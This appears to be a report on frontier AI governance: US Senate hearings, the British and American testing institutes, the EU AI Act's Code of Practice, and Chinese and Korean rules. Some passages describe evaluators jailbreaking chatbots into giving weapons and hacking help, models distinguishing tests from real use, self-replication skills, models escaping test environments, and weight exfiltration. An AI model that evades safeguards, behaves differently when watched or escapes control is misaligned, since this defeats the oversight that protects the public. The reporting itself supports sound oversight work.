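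Politics is a more likely reason for the timing. Cruz opened the hearing by attacking audits, risk assessments and government guidance, and said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them. An executive who repeated the 2023 proposal would have been arguing with the chairman. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

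OpenAI's business had also changed by 2025. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company was helping to build data centres under a $500 billion investment plan. In 2023 Altman had wanted licences mainly for future models, so his proposal put little burden on OpenAI at the time. Two years later the same rule would probably have applied to models that OpenAI was selling or about to sell.

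### The framework and the bill

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley drew on their hearings to publish a one-page framework for a law, with no legal text for Congress to vote on. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and could audit them. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense. The framework also called for disclosure about training data and the limits of models, export controls and protections for children.

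Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over any information the department requested, including a model's code and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile actors, and would then propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

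The pledges left government testers dependent on companies' goodwill for access, which the bill would change. But the bill is weaker than the 2023 framework at correcting problems, because a developer would only have to cooperate with testing to release a model, even one that tested badly.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman had argued against this kind of regulation throughout the May hearing. Congress has not passed it, and by 2026 it had newer oversight bills to consider.

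### Whether the hearings changed policy

Blumenthal introduced the May 2023 hearing as the first in a series meant to write the rules for AI, so the framework is the fairest place to look for the testimony's effect. Much of the framework came from the senators themselves. Blumenthal called for testing, disclosure and liability in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, and the right to sue was Hawley's idea.

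Licensing is more likely to have come from the hearings. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley mentioned it in his opening statement, but Altman, Marcus and Graham all argued for it during the session. Hawley openly doubted agencies that day, yet within four months he had endorsed a proposal for a licensing body. The hearings may have persuaded him, or he may have accepted the agency in exchange for the right to sue. Blumenthal could also have got the idea from his private talks with Altman.

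Other events that followed hearings had earlier causes. *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023) notes that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum the day after Amodei testified. But all four had promised the White House five days before the announcement that they would set up or join such a forum, and they could hardly have created one overnight. The White House pledges came two months after Altman's first hearing, and his written answers in June had spoken favourably of voluntary commitments, but the administration had begun its talks with the companies before he testified. In his opening statement at a 2025 hearing, Cruz announced a bill to relax rules for AI developers, so the witnesses cannot have given him the idea.

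Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill proposed compulsory federal testing less than five months after Altman had called prior approval disastrous in testimony. Companies evidently did not control the two senators' views, but a bill needs more than the support of two senators or a committee to become law. At the 2025 hearing, Cantwell complained that the Commerce Committee had approved seven bills the year before, including one on standards, and that all of them had stalled at the end of the session.

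Critics see the hearings mainly as a stage for the companies. Harris argued at one of them that technology companies call for regulation while their lobbyists try to kill or weaken every AI bill, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. In May 2023 Dick Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, called it historic that companies were pleading for regulation. OpenAI got credit for the request but never became subject to the regulation it requested. Blumenthal remarked that many industries favour regulation in general but oppose every specific rule, though he judged these witnesses to be sincere.

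The criticism fits the 2025 hearing best. Goldman described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential", and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, told the executives he slept better knowing they were behind the wheel. The criticism does not fit the September 2024 hearing, where the companies had no one on the panel and faced accusations about their security.

It also leaves out a drawback of public testimony for the companies. Journalists could compare Altman's two positions because he had stated both in public, and the closed Insight Forums left no such record. Public hearings can still lead to private talks, however. In 2025 Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman to have his staff work with the senators' staff on rules to protect children, and Altman said they would be delighted.

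## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

William Saunders and Sam Altman gave the Senate different accounts of OpenAI's security, and the senators couldn't check either one. To get its own evidence, a government needed staff who could run and attack the models. Britain began hiring such staff in 2023, and the United States set up a similar testing body within months.

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

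In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The next month Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's testing institute to this meeting. Sunak recalled that the three men told him the pace of development surprised even them. The White House had held a similar private meeting earlier in May.

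In June Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, took charge of the taskforce and sold his stake in the company to avoid a conflict of interest. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI).

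### The dispute over access

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the institute test their models before release. Google DeepMind appeared to be the exception, telling Politico that the institute had access to some of its most capable models for research and safety purposes.

The other companies mostly raised practical concerns. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. He wanted the two institutes to first agree on how to work together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

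Clegg had a point, since ten governments each running their own tests could delay a launch without learning much more than one government would. The British and American institutes had signed an agreement at the start of that month to cooperate on testing. But his answer also shows that the earlier promises had settled little. Neither Sunak's announcement nor the Bletchley agreement specified which models the companies would share, how long before release, or with what level of access, so it is hard to say whether any company broke its word.

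Anthropic gave the institute a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that month, argued that this access was probably shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off a model's safety filters. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the concern about shallow access is stronger, because testers with little time and a model that refuses dangerous requests may miss abilities that users find later.

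### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a second summit, held in Seoul. They were a more international group than the signatories of the White House pledges, and included Zhipu AI of China, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies also had to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in assessing the risks.

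The Seoul commitments went further than the White House pledges, which had contained no promise to hold back a dangerous model. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

### Compulsory reporting in the United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

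This was the first US requirement for frontier developers to report to the government, but its scope was narrow. Training GPT-4 had taken, by outside estimates, about a fifth of the general threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold was aimed at future models. The companies reported on tests they had run themselves. The order gave officials no authority to run a model or delay its release.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because Congress had never written it into AI law.

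The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) survived the order. Vice President Harris had announced it in London during the week of the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not depend on the reporting rules that Trump later abolished.

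### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes ran their first joint test in the autumn of 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes their access as "a limited period" before release and does not give the number of days.

Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might make the model seem less capable than it was. They then adjusted the instructions and the software around the model, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed the results. They still found and fixed a few bugs in the tasks at this stage.

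In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions to reach a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, such as a computer command. The software ran the command in a sealed-off environment, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model finished or reached the limit on steps.

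The institutes ran separate tests in four areas. They compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The table draws on NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and shows the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Well below human experts on most research questions, but at times above them when the model could use specialist software | Results withheld |
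| Hacking | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 36% of apprentice-level challenges (29%) |
| Software and AI development | 57% on a scale where 100% is the best improvement people had made to an AI model (48%) | 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Publicly known attacks got past them in most cases | Public and private attacks got past them routinely |

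Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking test, one of the two models solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5 percent) and the other solved 14 (35 percent). The institutes calculated the standard error, which measures how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks, by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about seven percentage points, nearly three times the 2.5-point gap between the models.

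The scores may also be too low. The institutes spent much less on running the model than it would cost to pay a person for the same work, and they acknowledged that users with more time would probably find better ways to use the model and get past its safeguards.

Anthropic received the initial findings of the joint test before it released the model. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned that the test had taken place. The public did not see the findings until 19 November, four weeks after the release, and the British biology results stayed private.

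Neither institute had the legal power to stop the release, and they warned readers of their report not to treat its findings as a judgment on whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Both had found that attackers could defeat the safeguards, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The release was not necessarily reckless, since similar attacks worked on other companies' models and this one fell short of human experts on most of the biology questions. But the institutes had set no level of risk that would count as a failure, so even a much worse result would have left the decision with Anthropic.

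A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 model, followed in December. It covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentioned the test but did not include the results.

### The new names of 2025

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office.

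The institute's research remained broader than its new name suggests. In March 2025 the government launched a £5 million grant fund that covered human oversight of AI as well as misuse, according to *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, published by the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute also continued to study whether models behave as intended and how they influence people, and published a study which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

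The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI stayed at NIST as the government's main tester of frontier models. It would still test them through voluntary agreements, focusing on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Its new duties included assessing foreign rivals' AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies, including the developers whose models it tested.

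### How Britain tests now

By March 2026 the British institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and its technical staff had grown from about 30 to over 100 in two years, according to DSIT (2026). AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. In October the government promised it another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

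The institute tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In May 2026 The Star described four of its experts asking a chatbot, in various ways, for the materials needed to make anthrax. When it refused, they used software to send it thousands of prompts until the chatbot gave them a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. The team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in only about six hours. The institute reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back.

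These repairs seem to have some effect. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Meanwhile, models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

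Newer tests measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. One was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but some models can distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The testers could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did.

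AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The Star reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can discuss its methods in general terms without handing over training records.

### Access withheld and restored

In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

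By September it had lost that position. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain new models until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 and told the institute that only some American organisations could use it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

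*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

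The 2026 interruption was short, but it showed that access depended on the US government's permission as well as on companies' willingness to cooperate, which had been the issue in the 2024 dispute. A British law requiring access would help with reluctant companies, but an American developer could face conflicting demands if its own government told it to refuse.

### The missing British bill

Labour came to power in July 2024. In its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, it promised to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers were expected to have a draft by the end of that year. Neither the draft nor a promised consultation had appeared by the spring of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill.

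Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later in 2026, had not introduced one by early December. The backbench Labour MP Alex Sobel had a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but bills without government support rarely become law. In October Narayan announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill before Parliament to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Any reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services, such as power or water, and not on the companies whose models caused the incident.

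A House of Commons committee has asked for much more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims and halt a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. A new regulator would enforce it, and the institute would supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense because companies may tell a research institute things that they would hide from a regulator. But companies could become less open with the institute if they expected it to pass everything on to the regulator.

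On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, he offered the companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but they were free to decline it.

### What a tester without legal powers can do

The British institute is most independent in its funding, which comes from taxpayers rather than developers' fees. Its staff are less insulated from the industry. Many came from AI companies. Most can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and some turned down offers worth millions to join.

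The institute writes its own tests, which gives it control over what it measures, but it does not decide what result is good enough. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each judges its own models against its own threshold. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept.

A developer decides how much access to give the institute, if any, although it does not choose the institute as it would an auditor. As a result, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of one company's model but not another's, and they could test GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1.

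The company sees the findings first. Some then go to security agencies and allied governments, and the public sees only part of them. It is sensible to keep a working method of making a weapon secret, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the institute has been too lenient. Staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, but they privately discuss their worries about new systems.

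The institute relies on the developer to fix the flaws it finds. If a developer disagreed about how serious a flaw was, or decided that a fix would take too long, the institute could warn ministers. But as of December 2026, British law gave neither the institute nor ministers a specific power to stop the release.

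## Legal duties in the European Union, China and South Korea

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to take a model off the market, a power British ministers lack. China and South Korea also impose legal duties on developers. China's rules apply before a chatbot reaches the public and deal mostly with the content it may produce. South Korea's law covers severe risks from very large models, but its fines are small and the government has suspended them.

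### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Every company that puts such a model on the market (a "provider" in the Act) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The definition, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US laws. The provider must then notify the Commission. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles'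 *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

A provider of such a model has four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on its safeguards
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion

The threshold may be too low. The experts who wrote the official guidance on these duties had assumed they would apply to only about five to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add a test based on capabilities. Otherwise a small regulator could spend much of its time on models far behind the frontier.

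Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or who should run them. The Commission left those details to a Code of Practice. Following the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act, but a company that does not follow it must show that it meets the same duties in another way.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, put out an open call for participants in July 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to the US Senate the year before. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session on 30 September, and participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published three drafts before the final text,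 which appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

Model providers attended the general sessions with the other participants, and the chairs also met them in separate workshops at each round of drafting. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using insider interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

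About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes. They could not unmute themselves at the general meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

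In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but the developers also had a smaller forum where they could argue directly with the drafters.

The Commission rejected the campaigners' charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers have dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because they are the Code's main addressees. That is a reasonable ground for hearing them separately, since they would have to carry out the tests and knew what was feasible, but it is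 an argument for unequal access, which Regnier denied existed.

The complaints grew as the text neared completion. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had obtained bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, their complaint concerned the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. This is a smaller role than writing the rules, but it still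 affects what the drafters read.

Because the drafts are public, there is unusually good evidence on whether access changed the text. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to drop "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that every provider must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and the final Code did not restore it to the compulsory list. According to ANSA (2025), members of the European Parliament complained in March 2025 that the drafts narrowed what legislators had agreed.

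The sequence fits the campaigners' account but does not prove it. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. A weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one, so the drafters had a legal reason to make the same change. Companies also did not get everything they wanted. The final Code requires external evaluation in many cases, although a source at an AI governance nonprofit told the campaign groups that the industry had pushed back against it.

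Companies had leverage because the Code was voluntary and the Commission wanted well-known companies to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had made signatures the measure of success. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that when the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs.

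### When the Code requires outside evaluators

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory to the safety and security chapter must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines levels, decides in advance which are acceptable, and may release a model only if it stays within them. Companies also set their own limits under the Seoul commitments, but under the Act the AI Office can hold them accountable for setting those limits too high.

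Before release, both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The Code defines independent evaluators as people or bodies with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They must have enough time, computing power and access, which can include access to a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

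The company can do without external evaluators in two cases.

1. The new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. The older model must have gone through the full assessment already or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new one must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.

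2. The company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is the Code's example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models is unlikely to cover a model that advances the frontier, because it would score higher than its predecessors. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is the bigger gap. Few organisations can test frontier models well, so a company might honestly find nobody, and one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set terms that good evaluators would reject. The AI Office could object, since the company must explain the missing evaluation in its report, but by then the model may already be on sale.

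After release, the company must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow its disclosure rules. Those rules can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The same exception for similarly safe models applies.

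The Code leaves open who pays for the tests before release. A strict reading of its ban on financial dependence would rule out an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, but perhaps not one for which that developer's contract is one of many.

### Reports to the AI Office

A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each new model by the day of release. The report covers the test results, the reasons for judging the risks acceptable and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test. A signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days late.

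The EU system is far from licensing, since the deadline lets a company file its report and launch on the same day. The report must be unredacted unless national security law in the company's home country requires redactions. That exception looked minor in 2025 but has mattered more since the White House's 2026 request interrupted British testing.

Companies give the public less information than they give the AI Office. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material.

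A company must report an incident within two days of learning that its model was involved if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Unlike in California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage also counts as a breach.

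### Who signed

Twenty-one organisations had signed the whole Code by September 2026, according to the European Commission. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for frontier models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, as it had announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, is on the list.

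A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has told signatories it will focus on whether they follow the Code, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their methods in more detail.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

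The AI Office could not enforce the duties in the first year after they became law. Since August 2026 it has had three main powers, which Christoph describes as steps on a ladder.

The Commission can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that includes source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

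The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. The first asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The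 Commission did not name the recipients of this set, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the safety requests followed several incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. By early December, the information requests were the only publicly known formal use of the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, and it had announced no fine or recall under them.

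Three months is too short to judge whether the office will go further, but its size is a concern. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe. The Code's safety experts had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. They cited Britain's institute as the model for recruitment, with its higher pay, faster hiring and staff who travel to California to find candidates. The EU office has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks, but a smaller technical team.

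The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date of their enforcement. It postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It affects frontier oversight indirectly by adding to the work of the AI Office, which now also supervises AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

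### China's filing system

China's rules for chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act became law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that only develops a model or uses it internally does not have to file anything.

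In China, a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator. In practice this covers any general chatbot. Filing is legally a form of registration, but companies wait for it to go through before they launch, so it works much like a licence. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

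The company runs the first round of tests or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. That office puts its own questions to the model before passing the file to Beijing. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and sets pass marks, and a national standard largely carried these over in 2025. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

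China's pass marks are more exact than any in the EU or South Korea. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and commercial misconduct. The 2024 standard tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it contains no test for these risks. A model could therefore pass every question and still be dangerous in the ways that most concern the EU's AI Office.

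The Chinese state has far more control over developers than the filing rules alone give it. Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, and the authorities can suspend a service. State-backed investors hold 1 percent stakes, known as golden shares, in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. But the government also wants these companies to compete with American ones, and it has sometimes made concessions to them. The April 2023 draft of the measures would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was truthful. After public comments, which included objections from industry, the final version required only that they take effective steps to improve the data's quality.

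China has no general AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. In January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law added a brief provision on AI risk monitoring. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement places no duty on companies, but such standards could cover the training and internal use of models, which the filing rules do not cover.

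### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry or regulates "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and energy. One article requires the developer of any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations to identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life cycle, set up a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

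South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's. No Korean model had reached it when the law took effect, so the duty applies first to foreign developers, if it applies to any. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can hold responsible.

South Korea's law lets a developer meet the duty by assessing itself, without an outside evaluator. The law supports voluntary certification, and the government opened an AI Safety Institute inside a state-funded research institute in November 2024. The ministry can demand documents, send investigators, and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

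A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has promised to impose no fines for at least the first year, so the earliest could come in late January 2027. It has also promised to investigate only serious cases, such as deaths, during that time. The grace period helps small Korean firms that have never dealt with such rules. It makes little difference to a frontier developer, for which even the full fine would be trivial. The order itself might influence such a developer, as might the prospect of a public dispute with the government of a country where it wants to do business.

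### State control and independence

| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Legislators set the duties and appointed experts wrote the Code, but companies set their own risk limits | The internet regulator and a state standards committee | Legislators and the science ministry, with companies judging their own risks |
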